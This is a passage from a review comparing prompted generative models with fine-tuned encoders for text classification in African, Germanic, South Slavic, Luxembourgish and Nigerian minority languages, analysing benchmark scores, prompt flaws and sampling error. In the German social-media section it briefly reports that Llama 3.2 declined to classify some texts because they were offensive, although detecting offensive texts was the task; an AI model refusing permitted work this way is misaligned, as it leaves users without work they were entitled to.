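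The team reported the best prompt so that sensitivity to wording would not put any model at a disadvantage. This makes sense for ranking generative models against each other, since a prompt that suits GPT-4o may not suit Gemini. But only someone with labelled texts can find the best prompt.

One form of this objection is that the best score is partly luck. If all five prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of five independent scores would be on average 1.16 standard errors above their mean. The inference dataset has 600 pairs in each of 16 languages, or 9,600 in all, which gives GPT-4o's score of 64.3 a standard error of about half a point. Luck would then add about 0.6 points. The true figure is higher because the pairs are translations of one another, but even with only 600 independent pairs, luck would add no more than 2.3 points. The best prompt beat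 the average by 5.9 points, so most of the difference must come from the prompts themselves.

The more serious form of the problem is that a user without labels can't tell which prompt is best. For hate speech, a prompt picked at random from the five would have scored 14 points lower on average than the best one. The best-prompt score is in effect an oracle score, like that of a checkpoint chosen using target-language labels.

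The average is also flawed, because it penalises a model for bad prompts that nobody would keep. One of the five prompts for sorting news stories lists "geography" as a category where the other four list "business", so a model that follows it must get every business story wrong. A few minutes spent checking the prompts would have caught this error, without any labelled data.

A low average can also come from a single failed prompt. GPT-4o's best hate speech prompt scored 63.5 and the average across all five was 49.5, so the other four averaged 46. All four could have scored near 46, or three could have scored 60 and the fourth 4. One of the hate speech prompts tells the model to explain its reasoning before giving the label, while the others ask for the label alone. If the parser handled the longer answers badly, part of the 14-point gap between the best score and the average comes from parsing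 errors rather than failures to recognise hate speech.

It would be fairer to choose the prompt on validation texts and report its score on the test set. AfroXLMR was trained on thousands of labels, so allowing the prompted model a hundred or so would hardly favour it. That would usually be enough to detect a prompt that is 14 points worse, but not one that is 2 points worse. For someone with a small validation set, AfroXLMR's lead over GPT-4o was probably closer to 7 points than to 12.5.

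Labelled examples can also go into the prompt. With five examples, GPT-4o's score on hate speech rose from 63.5 to 69.3, which removed over 40 per cent of AfroXLMR's lead. Its scores on sentiment, topic and inference changed by less than half a point, and its score fell from 74.0 to 71.6 on intents, where five examples can cover at most five of the 40 classes. The examples helped Gemma 2 27B far more, raising its score on intents from 35.2 to 56.7 and on inference from 42.8 to 56.0.

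When examples were added to the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 62.0 to 35.9 on inference, close to chance, and to 24.4 on four-option reading comprehension questions, where guessing would give 25. Because the model could do both tasks without examples, the format of the examples or the way the software parsed the answers is a more likely cause than a lack of ability.

### The number of classes

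The intent result suggests that prompting falls further behind as the list of classes grows. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, tested this in Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They used four datasets, each available in all eight languages:

- tweets with three sentiment classes
- Bible verses with six topics, such as faith, sin and grace
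- commands to a voice assistant, sorted into 18 broad areas called scenarios
- the same commands, sorted into 60 intents

They compared zero-shot prompting with several kinds of trained classifier. The simplest was logistic regression, which trains only an output layer on vectors from a fixed encoder. They also fine-tuned mBERT and Qwen2.5-7B, a generative model, separately in each language. The accuracies below are averages over the eight languages, worked out from the published scores:

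| Method | Sentiment (3) | Bible topics (6) | Scenarios (18) | Intents (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 66.4 | 51.6 | 63.1 | 66.4 |
| Aya-Expanse 8B, zero-shot | 67.1 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 59.6 | 34.8 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| FastFit, ten labelled texts per class | 50.5 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 67.1 |
| Logistic regression, all training texts | 62.0 | 53.6 | 75.4 | 82.1 |
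| mBERT, all training texts | 56.0 | 64.0 | 88.9 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all training texts | 60.3 | 63.9 | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| Logistic regression, synthetic texts | 56.9 | 48.6 | 67.9 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, synthetic texts | 53.1 | 49.6 | 75.6 | 57.9 |

GPT-4 beat mBERT by 10 points on sentiment and lost to it on the other three tasks. Vajjala and Shimangaud conclude that zero-shot prompting works well for sentiment but trails trained classifiers on other tasks, especially those with more categories. The sentiment finding needs some qualification because GPT-4's lead depends heavily on Hindi and Arabic, where mBERT scored only 33 and 45 per cent. In French, mBERT scored 68 per cent and GPT-4 only 54. Vajjala and Shimangaud trained each classifier once, on 1,839 tweets per language, so some of mBERT's low scores may come from failed training runs. Logistic regression did better than mBERT on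 sentiment, trailing GPT-4 by only 4 points.

mBERT's lead over GPT-4 does not grow steadily with the number of classes either. It was 12 points with six classes, 26 points with 18 classes and 18 points with 60 classes. The last two figures are the most informative because they come from the same texts with different labels. GPT-4 did better with 60 labels than with 18 in all eight languages.

This is odd, because each intent belongs to one scenario, so a model that identifies the right intent has also identified the right scenario. Looking up the scenario for each intent GPT-4 chose would have given an accuracy of at least 66.4 per cent on scenarios, but asking it for the scenario directly gave 63.1 per cent. GPT-4 evidently understood many commands whose scenario it got wrong, probably because the boundaries of a broad label are less clear. Aya-Expanse showed the same pattern, but Qwen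 did better with the 18 scenario labels than with the 60 intent labels.

How well the class names convey the annotators' rules therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes. A reader who knows the Bible well could still disagree with the dataset about whether a verse belongs under faith or grace. AfroBench is consistent with this, since its hate speech task has only three classes but a much wider gap than topic classification, which has seven.

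Differences in the amount of training data are another reason for caution. The scenario and intent classifiers were trained on about 12,000 commands per language, compared with 1,839 tweets for sentiment and 860 verses for Bible topics, so the tasks with the most classes also had the most training data. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, researchers would have to merge or remove labels while keeping the texts and the amount of training data fixed.

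Qwen allows a cleaner comparison, because the table includes the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without fine-tuning. Training on labelled texts raised its accuracy by less than a point on sentiment but by 29 to 33 points on the other tasks. Up to 10 per cent of some open models' answers contained unwanted explanations, which the researchers counted as errors, so some of the gain may come from learning the output format, and the rest must come from the labels. Fine-tuned Qwen and mBERT were within about 1.5 points of each other on three of the four tasks, though Qwen is about 40 times larger. On these tasks, training data made far more difference than the choice between an encoder and a generative model.

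Zero-shot prompting performed more evenly across languages. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-4's best and worst languages were 13 points apart, compared with 23 for mBERT and 29 for logistic regression. mBERT's score of 35 per cent on Italian Bible verses, compared with 72 on Spanish ones, inflates its gap. There are only 111 test verses per language and the team did not repeat the training, so the low Italian score probably reflects an unlucky run rather than the language.

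### Few labels and synthetic labels

Few teams have 12,000 labelled texts, but most could label ten per class. Vajjala and Shimangaud tested training on samples of that size with FastFit, a fine-tuning method designed for small samples and many classes. It trains a multilingual encoder to give texts similar vectors if they share a class and dissimilar ones if they don't, and it also compares the texts token by token.

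FastFit beat GPT-4 by 6 points on Bible topics with 60 labelled texts per language, and by 9 points on scenarios with 180. It needed 600 labels to match GPT-4 on intents, and it was 16 points behind on sentiment, where it had only 30 labels. The paper advises practitioners to collect a few labels for every task except sentiment, but the intent result gives little support for that if GPT-4 is available. FastFit clearly beat Qwen and Aya-Expanse, which run on a laptop, on topics, scenarios and intents.

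To train classifiers without human labels, the researchers asked GPT-4, Aya-Expanse and Qwen to write texts for each class, such as a positive Arabic tweet, and trained on the results. They generated 1,800 texts per language for sentiment and for Bible topics, and 13,500 for the commands. A company could pay for these texts once and then classify with its own small model, instead of paying for every request. The saving is smaller in Arabic and Hindi, because texts in non-Latin scripts took up to three times as many tokens to generate.

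The classifiers trained on synthetic texts did worse than GPT-4 on three tasks but better on scenarios, where Qwen beat it by more than 12 points even though GPT-4 had written a third of the synthetic texts. The way the researchers made the scenario data may explain this result. They reused the texts written for the 60 intents and labelled each one with the scenario that its intent belongs to. The classifier could therefore learn which intents each scenario covers, but GPT-4's prompt didn't include this information. Listing the intents under each scenario in the prompt might have closed much of the gap.

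Qwen reached 86.0 per cent on intent classification when trained on human-labelled data and 57.9 per cent when trained on synthetic data, although the synthetic set was slightly larger. Generated texts reflect the model's representation of each class, which can differ from the annotators' definition. Zero-shot prompting has the same weakness.

### Encoders and generative models in Germanic languages

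ScandEval compares generative models given a few labelled examples with encoders fine-tuned on many. In *Encoder vs Decoder*, Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) fine-tuned the encoders on 1,024 texts per dataset. For text classification, they gave the generative models 12 labelled examples in the prompt, with the instructions and class names in the language of the dataset. They evaluated every model ten times, each time resampling the test texts and drawing new examples for the generative models.

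The benchmark has two text classification tasks, sentiment analysis and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (linguistic acceptability). The overall ranking also includes finding names and answering questions about a passage.

Averaging accuracy across easy and hard datasets isn't sensible, so the team devised a rank score. The best model on a dataset gets 1. Each model after that gets the same rank score as the model or tied group above it, unless it is significantly worse. In that case, its rank score rises by the difference between their results divided by the standard deviation of all the models' results. For example, if the top three models reach 80, 79 and 70, the first two do not differ significantly, and the standard deviation across all models is 10, the rank scores are 1, 1 and 2. A model's rank scores are then averaged over the datasets in a language, and lower is better.

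| Language | Best encoder | Best generative model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.09 | 1.44 |
| Norwegian | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| German | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Dutch | 1.42 | 1.69 |
| Faroese | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| Icelandic | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Danish | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Swedish | 1.33 | 1.07 |

Encoders led in five languages, generative models led in two, and the two types tied in Icelandic. The best generative model was a version of GPT-4 in every language except Swedish, where it was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that AI Sweden had adapted. That model's success did not carry over to Norwegian, a closely related language, where it scored 2.82, the worst result in the published extract of the Norwegian ranking.

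These rankings are limited evidence about text classification. Nielsen and colleagues found that generative models were strong at answering questions and weak at finding names and judging grammar, while the pattern for sentiment was weaker and varied between languages. The huge gap in Faroese comes from a ranking with no sentiment or question-answering data, only name-finding and grammar, the two tasks that suit encoders. The 2.69 is therefore of almost no use to a company that wants to sort Faroese customer reviews. The Icelandic ranking also lacks sentiment data.

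Generative models did substantially better than encoders on the English sentiment dataset, but on no other sentiment dataset. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the English dataset was either unusually easy or already in the models' training data. The paper's list of translated class names also swaps positive and negative in German and Dutch, for example giving "Positiv" as the German for negative. This may be only a misprint, but if the software used those names, the examples in the prompt labelled negative texts as positive and vice versa, and the generative models' sentiment scores in both languages are too low.

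Acceptability is a clearer case. A speaker of Danish can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, but a dataset may contain particular kinds of error in particular proportions. An encoder can learn what to look for from a thousand examples, but 12 are barely enough to show it. More recently, fine-tuned encoders still beat prompted models by a clear margin on acceptability in *ltzGLUE* (2026), a set of tests for Luxembourgish.

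ScandEval has since become EuroEval. Its leaderboard covered 18 European languages by March 2026, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), and still compared fine-tuned encoders with generative models given few or no examples. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) describes the same limit of 1,024 training texts, with ten random seeds for each encoder. This limit lowers the encoders' scores wherever more labelled data exist. In AfriSenti, for example, Igbo alone has ten times as many training tweets.

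### Results for newer models

Ojo and colleagues later added several models to the shorter version of AfroBench. The scores below are averages over its 14 African languages:

| Model | Intent | Topic | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 78.4 | 83.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 84.4 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.6 | 81.3 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.5 | 84.9 | 66.5 |
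| Gemma 2 27B | 31.4 | 66.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.2 | 74.2 | 51.2 |

GPT-4.1 gained 6 points on intents over GPT-4o. If the gain were the same on the full dataset, AfroXLMR's lead on intents would fall from about 20 points to 14. Scores on topic and inference, where GPT-4o was already level or slightly ahead, changed by less than 2 points. The open Gemma models improved much more, gaining 24 points on intents from one version to the next, so the case against using open models for African languages is somewhat weaker than the original results suggested.

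GPT-4.1 is itself an old model now. Sahara, a separate benchmark for African languages that Adebara, Toyin and colleagues introduced in *Where Are We?*, gives some idea of the progress since. On the leaderboard that UBC NLP maintains, GPT-4.1 averaged 36.0, GPT-5 averaged 50.0 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro averaged 55.7. These averages combine four component scores, which improved very unevenly. Between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two rose by 28 and 39 points and the other two by only 5 and 7. The rise of about 20 points in the average therefore doesn't mean that classification improved by 20 points. Sahara's figures also can't be compared directly with AfroXLMR's scores, which come from different data.

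The finding that prompted models trail fine-tuned ones by a wide margin on average is the most likely to be obsolete. In the 2026 emotion study by Piccolo and colleagues, the decision model Jev came within a point of an encoder fine-tuned on in-domain data. Fine-tuning's advantage on tasks with unusual or poorly described labels is likely to last longer, because even a stronger model can't learn a labeling convention that is absent from both its prompt and its training data. Better label descriptions and a few well-chosen examples could supply some of that information, but most of these benchmarks included neither in their prompts.

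## Studies of single languages and language families

A benchmark the size of AfroBench has to take most of its labels from existing datasets. A team that studies one language, or a few related ones, can collect texts written in the language instead of translating English ones, and have people who know the language label them. It can also keep the test set off the internet, so that the labels are less likely to end up in a model's training data. Few studies do all of this, and some of their comparisons are less well controlled than they appear.

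### Ten systems on South Slavic texts

In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared nine generative models with fine-tuned encoders on 14 test sets. The sets fall into four groups, each with its own encoder, a version of XLM-R.

| Task | Classes | Test texts | Training data for the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from parliament | 3 | English 2,600, Croatian 1,336, Serbian 1,074, Bosnian 190 | 13,000 sentences in seven languages |
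| Genre of web texts | 8 | English 272; Croatian, Macedonian and Slovenian 80 each | 1,772 texts in English and Slovenian |
| Topic of news articles | 17 | Croatian 291, Slovenian 282 | 15,000 articles in four languages |
| Topic of parliamentary speeches | 22 | English 876, Serbian 874, Croatian 869, Bosnian 824 | About 30,000 speeches from 29 parliaments |

Genre here means the kind of text, such as news, instructions, promotion or forum discussion. Human annotators labelled all the test texts, but the team has published only the sentiment sets. The prompts were in English and contained a brief description of each class and an instruction to answer with the number of the right one. Each model ran once.

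The team ranked the ten systems on every test set and averaged the ranks, so 1 would mean first place everywhere:

| System | 11 South Slavic sets | 3 English sets | All 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.45 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| GPT-5 | 2.55 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| Fine-tuned encoders | 2.82 | 4.67 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.55 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.73 | 5.67 | 5.71 |
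| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.82 | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.73 | 9.00 | 8.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The paper concludes that prompting can match fine-tuning, which seems right for the best two or three models. The top models in the South Slavic column are very close, with ranks across 11 test sets adding up to 27 for GPT-4o, 28 for GPT-5 and 31 for the encoders. Ranks don't show the size of each lead, and they give a set of 80 texts as much weight as one of 1,336.

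The results behind this average differ by task. On sentiment, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1-Distill consistently did worse than the encoder. On genre and both topic tasks, the encoders beat most of the generative models, and their lead was clearest on South Slavic genre. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute the encoder's high genre scores to their removal of ambiguous texts from those sets before and during annotation. But easier texts should have helped GPT-5 as well, so this does not fully explain the lead. The genre encoder had no Croatian or Macedonian training texts, so its results in those two languages come from zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

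Prompting did best on the sentiment task, but this result is weaker evidence because sentiment is the only task whose test labels are public.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill returned nonexistent labels for 8 per cent of the news articles and 4 per cent of the genre texts. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral did so less than 1 per cent of the time, too rarely to affect their ranks much.

In February 2026, CLASSLA, CLARIN.SI's knowledge centre for South Slavic languages, announced a public dashboard of these results, which the team is extending to newer models.

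### The English advantage

The sentiment and parliamentary topic datasets cover both English and South Slavic languages and were built the same way for each language. Eight generative models, excluding DeepSeek-R1-Distill, scored 2 to 7 macro-F1 points higher in English on sentiment and 3 to 10 points higher on topic. The gaps were 2 points on sentiment and 5 on topic for GPT-5, and 7 and 10 for Qwen 3. Llama 3.3 officially supports eight languages, none of them South Slavic, yet its gaps of 5 and 7 points were typical.

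Part of the topic gap probably has nothing to do with how well the models know the languages. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the parliamentary topic data and ParlaCAP, the encoder in the comparison above. ParlaCAP's training data included 1,000 speeches from each parliament, plus a few hundred on one rare topic, so English had no special advantage at that stage. ParlaCAP still scored about 4 points higher in English than its average in the other three languages. The Bosnian set was the hardest for GPT-4o and for every encoder they tested. The annotator found its debates less structured and more of its speeches borderline. If some speeches are harder to classify whatever their language, the gap due to language is smaller than 3 to 10 points.

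### Sampling error in small test sets

Three of the genre sets have only 80 texts. If a classifier gets a share p of n texts right, the usual 95 per cent interval for its accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

With p = 0.80 and n = 80, the standard error is 0.045 and the interval is 0.80 ± 0.09. A classifier with a measured accuracy of 80 per cent could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 71 to 89 per cent.

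| Test set | Texts | 95% interval around 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Genre, one South Slavic language | 80 | ± 8.8 points |
| Sentiment, Bosnian | 190 | ± 5.7 |
| News topics, Croatian | 291 | ± 4.6 |
| Parliamentary topics, Croatian | 869 | ± 2.7 |
| Sentiment, English | 2,600 | ± 1.5 |

In a set of 80 texts, a five-point lead is a net difference of four texts, so the order of two generative models within one language could easily be chance. The encoder's lead on genre is more credible because it appears in three languages, with 240 texts in total.

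Macro-F1 is less stable still, since the English genre set has a single legal text and the Macedonian one a single opinion piece.

### Training on labels from GPT-4o

The main text of the South Slavic study describes both topic encoders as fine-tuned on labelled data, but its appendix says that GPT-4o produced the labels. Human annotators labelled only the sentiment and genre training data. On six of the 14 test sets, therefore, the study compares generative models, including GPT-4o, with an encoder trained on GPT-4o's labels.

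*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024) tests a method in which a large generative model, the teacher, labels texts from instructions alone, and a small encoder, the student, trains on those labels. The texts were news articles in Croatian, Slovenian, Catalan and Greek. After training on 15,000 articles, the student scored a macro-F1 of 0.746, compared with 0.731 for the teacher, GPT-4o. With 1,000 training articles, the student scored about four points below GPT-4o.

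GPT-4o seems to have been about as reliable as a human annotator. Agreement between annotators is usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who labelled the same 339 articles had an alpha of 0.73 with each other, and 0.69 and 0.75 with GPT-4o. When one of them labelled the articles again, the new labels had an alpha of only 0.80 with the old ones. A classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.75 may therefore have little room for improvement on this task. Agreement was above 0.90 on sport and weather but averaged 0.43 on "economy, business and finance", where many stories could also count as technology or environment.

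In the news experiments, classification transferred unusually well between languages. Kuzman and Ljubešić trained one student per language, each on 5,000 articles, and tested every student in all four languages. Macro-F1 averaged 0.70 whether or not the training and test languages matched. The student trained on Croatian scored higher on Greek (0.739) than the student trained on Greek (0.706), although with about 300 test articles per language, the difference may be due to chance. Wu and Dredze found a transfer loss of 19 points on news topics with the older mBERT. A better encoder probably explains much of the improvement, but GPT-4o's use of the same label descriptions in every language may also have helped.

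For parliamentary speeches, ParlaCAP again came close to its teacher:

| Macro-F1 | English | Croatian | Serbian | Bosnian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| ParlaCAP, trained on GPT-4o's labels | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Best encoder trained on human labels from other sources | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The method can also fill a gap in the training data. Only 145 of the original speeches were labeled "public lands", and F1 for that class was 0.30. The team searched the machine-translated debates for terms such as "national park" and "forest fire", had GPT-4o label the hits, and added 779 speeches to the class, after which its F1 rose to 0.80.

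*Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* attributes ParlaCAP's lead over the encoders in the last row to its training on parliamentary speeches. That is probably part of the reason, but one of those encoders, judging by its name, was also trained on such speeches and scored no higher than the others. Another likely reason is that GPT-4o and the test annotators used the same label descriptions, while the other encoders learned from annotators who followed different guidelines.

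The selection of test speeches may add to the lead. To get enough examples of rare topics, the team had GPT-4o label 10,000 speeches from each parliament, then drew 40 from each of its 22 labels for human annotation. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 10,000 speeches are about culture, and that GPT-4o labels 60 of them correctly and the other 40 as "government operations", a label it gives to 2,000 speeches in all. If its culture label is always correct, the 40 speeches drawn from that label will all be about culture, but the 40 drawn from government operations will include, on average, fewer than one of the missed culture speeches. GPT-4o will then appear to identify about 98 per cent of culture speeches, when the true figure is 60 per cent. This bias favours both GPT-4o and an encoder that imitates it. The news test set has the same problem, because Kuzman and Ljubešić also balanced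 it by GPT-4o's labels.

The encoders' topic scores therefore measure how much of GPT-4o's labelling a much smaller model can reproduce. They don't show whether an encoder trained on thousands of human labels would do better or worse. Only the sentiment and genre results compare prompting with training on human labels, and prompting does better on one task and worse on the other.

### Speed and cost

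If a student model can only match its teacher, the reason to train it is speed. In the South Slavic study, the ParlaCAP encoder took 0.02 seconds per speech. Most of the generative models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, 30 to 70 times as long, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds, 275 times as long. These differences are far larger than the study's own description of most generative models as "three to seven times slower" than the encoder.

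The team wanted to label about 8 million speeches. Labelling them one at a time would take the encoder just under two days, most of the generative models two to four months, and GPT-5 about 17 months. Sending many requests at once would save time but not money. Labelling 34,800 training speeches with GPT-4o cost about $100 at a discounted rate for bulk requests, so labelling all 8 million would have cost roughly $23,000. For a few thousand texts, neither the time nor the price matters much.

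The times also depend on the equipment. The team ran the open models on its own servers and reached the others over the internet, so the times measure whole services rather than the models alone.

### German social media

*Exploring the Limits of LLMs for German Text Classification* (Leitner and Rehm, 2025) reports that fine-tuning performed best on all 13 tasks, which come from five datasets of tweets, Facebook comments and other social media texts. The tasks include detecting offensive language, judging the credibility of tweets about COVID-19 and identifying speech acts (what a sentence does, such as asserting or requesting something).

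The study has no encoders. Leitner and Rehm prompted three generative models with 3 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.2, EuroLLM and Teuken. They then fine-tuned the base versions of these models, and a fourth called BübleLM, with QLoRA, a method that compresses a model, freezes it and trains a small adapter. The prompts were in German and defined every class. The table takes the best model for each task and averages macro-F1 over tasks with a similar number of classes:

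| Classes | Tasks | Zero-shot | Eight examples per class | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 6 or 17 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The best zero-shot scores for detecting offensive and toxic posts were about 0.6. Leitner and Rehm call the models surprisingly good at this, which is generous because tossing a coin for each post would score nearly 0.5. On one offensive-language task, Teuken had an average recall of 0.50, an average precision of 0.16 and a macro-F1 of 0.24. A classifier would get these scores by labelling every tweet offensive when about a third of them are.

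The models also had trouble with the answer format. Without examples in the prompt, EuroLLM gave a one-word answer, as instructed, only 79 per cent of the time. It sometimes misspelled a label, writing "OPFN" for "OFFN". Llama 3.2 declined to classify some texts because they were offensive, even though the task was to detect offensive texts. With 100 examples in the prompt, Llama scored lower than it did zero-shot on two of the datasets.

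German is among the better-covered languages in this research, so lack of exposure to it probably does not explain these results. The size of the models is a better explanation. The study does not show how GPT-5 would have done, so the study's results should not count as evidence that prompting in general fails in German. They do show that a team limited to models of this size should fine-tune them if it has labeled data. Even on the smallest dataset, which had only 643 tweets, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.67 at sorting tweets into six topics, against 0.40 for the best prompted model.

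### Luxembourgish

Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers and a spelling that is still being standardised. *ltzGLUE* compares six fine-tuned encoders with four prompted models, of which GPT-5-mini was the best overall. The encoders include LuxemBERT, which was built for the language. The table gives F1 scores for the classification tasks:

| Task | Best encoder | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 3 classes | 58.7 | 56.4 |
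| Acceptability, right or wrong | 90.0 | 75.2 |
| Acceptability, type of error | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| News topic, 5 classes | 99.0 | 89.3 |
| Whether a headline fits its article | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Inference, 2 classes | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| Intent | 91.7 | 38.3 |

Zero-shot and fine-tuned models perform about equally well on sentiment classification. The sentences come from commentaries and readers' letters originally written in Luxembourgish on the news site RTL. Only 54 of the 926 test sentences are positive, so a gap of two points in macro-F1 means little. The two annotators also often disagreed about the sentences' sentiment, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.45.

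The gap on acceptability is large, but it partly reflects how the researchers made the data. They took correct sentences from a dictionary and damaged them in one of four ways: changing a verb form, changing an adjective ending, deleting two or three words, or replacing a word with its rarest recorded spelling. The encoders trained on more than 14,000 sentences, while the prompt for GPT-5-mini gives only the names of the error types ("syntax", "verb", "ortho" and "adj") and doesn't explain that "syntax" means missing words. Learners' essays would contain different errors, and the encoders' lead might well be smaller on them.

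The headline and inference results need more caution. The paper's discussion puts the encoder mmBERT ahead of GPT-5-mini on both tasks, but its results table shows the reverse. The inference comparison favours GPT-5-mini for two reasons. GPT-5-mini helped prepare the data by rejecting low-quality sentence pairs and flagging labels as wrong, so the remaining pairs may suit it. The encoders also had only 1,876 training pairs and barely beat guessing. Training them first on MultiNLI's English pairs would have made them much stronger. GPT-5-mini would probably still have an advantage, since two of the other prompted models, which weren't used in the filtering, scored 72 and 73.

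The intent result is too flawed to use because the published prompt leaves out six of the test's ten classes, which cover 34 of its 66 requests. A model that answers only with the listed classes can score at most 40, and GPT-5-mini scored 38.3. The researchers also discarded malformed answers before scoring, which may have raised the prompted models' scores on every task.

### Four minority languages of Nigeria

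Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro are related languages spoken mainly in Akwa Ibom State in southern Nigeria. Ibibio has about 3.7 million speakers and Oro about 400,000. For *Ibom NLP*, Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues (2025) had linguists who speak these languages translate English sentences from Wikipedia, then copied the labels for seven topics from SIB-200. The dataset therefore contains no text originally written in the four languages. Each language has 701 training sentences and 204 test sentences.

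The team fine-tuned six encoders and prompted four generative models. The table shows accuracy for some of these models. AfroXLMR-61L is AfroXLMR with further pre-training in 61 African languages.

| System | English | Anaang | Efik | Ibibio | Oro | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 91.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| AfroXLMR-61L, fine-tuned | 90.4 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
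| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 89.2 | 60.8 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | 87.8 | 70.1 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 51.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 examples | 88.7 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 65.2 | 74.8 |

Kalejaiye and colleagues describe zero-shot Gemini 2.5 Flash as competitive with encoders trained on 701 sentences in each language. This is true on average. The paper's averages for the encoders appear to leave out Anaang, but including it changes little. Gemini scored 0.5 to 7.4 points higher than AfroXLMR-61L in three languages but 15.5 points lower in Oro, which belongs to a different branch of the language family from the other three. With 204 test sentences, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so Gemini's loss in Oro is much more certain than its lead in Anaang.

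Twenty labelled examples in the prompt raised Gemini's average by almost seven points and nearly closed the gap in Oro. Five examples did not help GPT-4.1, whose average fell slightly. These results suggest that an Ibibio speaker could label 20 sentences in an afternoon and get better results by giving them to Gemini than by using an encoder trained on 701.

The choice of generative model mattered more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead of Gemini in English but almost 19 points behind it in the Ibom languages, so their English scores would not have helped in choosing between them for those languages.

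### Task and language coverage

The four studies make more sense when sorted by task than by language:

| Study | Strongest prompted models | Fine-tuning ahead | About level, or prompting ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Slavic | GPT-5, GPT-4o | Genre | Sentiment; topics, against encoders trained on GPT-4o's labels |
| German | Models of 3 to 9 billion weights | All 13 tasks | None |
| Luxembourgish | GPT-5-mini | Acceptability, news topic | Sentiment, headlines, inference |
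| Ibom languages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Topic in Oro | Topic in Anaang, Efik and Ibibio |

Zero-shot and fine-tuned models score similarly on sentiment in both studies that test it with large models. Fine-tuned models again do best where the labels follow rules that a short prompt does not convey, as with genre and artificial grammar errors. On topic classification, fine-tuned models do better in some cases and zero-shot models in others. The encoders had almost 10,000 Luxembourgish stories to learn from, sorted by RTL's own editors, compared with 701 sentences in each Ibom language.

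Language coverage does not predict whether prompting or fine-tuning performs better. Prompting did worst in German, which has by far the most text online of the languages in the table. Within a single study, where the models and the task stay the same, accuracy is much lower in languages with less coverage, but this is true of both methods. From English to the average of the Ibom languages, accuracy fell by 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4.1. It also fell by 22 points for AfroXLMR-61L, which had 701 training sentences in each Ibom language, so labeled data in a language evidently does not make up for a model's lack of exposure to it.

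Pre-training on a language does not guarantee a good score in it either. AfroXLMR-61L's pre-training data included Efik but none of the other three languages. Serengeti, another encoder for African languages, was pre-trained on both Efik and Ibibio but scored 59.1 and 55.9 in them. Those scores are well below AfroXLMR-61L's and also below Serengeti's own 67.4 in Anaang, which was not in its pre-training data. Kalejaiye and colleagues suggest that Serengeti is too small or covers too many languages, about 500.

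Google states that Gemini supports more than 400 languages but does not list them, so outsiders cannot check its coverage. Small open models are easier to study. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model with 125 million weights on South Africa's eleven official written languages and published each language's share of the training text. Afrikaans and English together made up 84 per cent, isiXhosa 4 per cent and Tshivenda 0.05 per cent. Limiting Afrikaans and English to a quarter each made the model worse at downstream tasks, perhaps because it left less text to train on. Despite isiXhosa's small share, the model reached a macro-F1 of 78.5 on isiXhosa news classification after fine-tuning on labelled stories in more than one language.

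## Testing whether zero-shot and fine-tuned scores are equal

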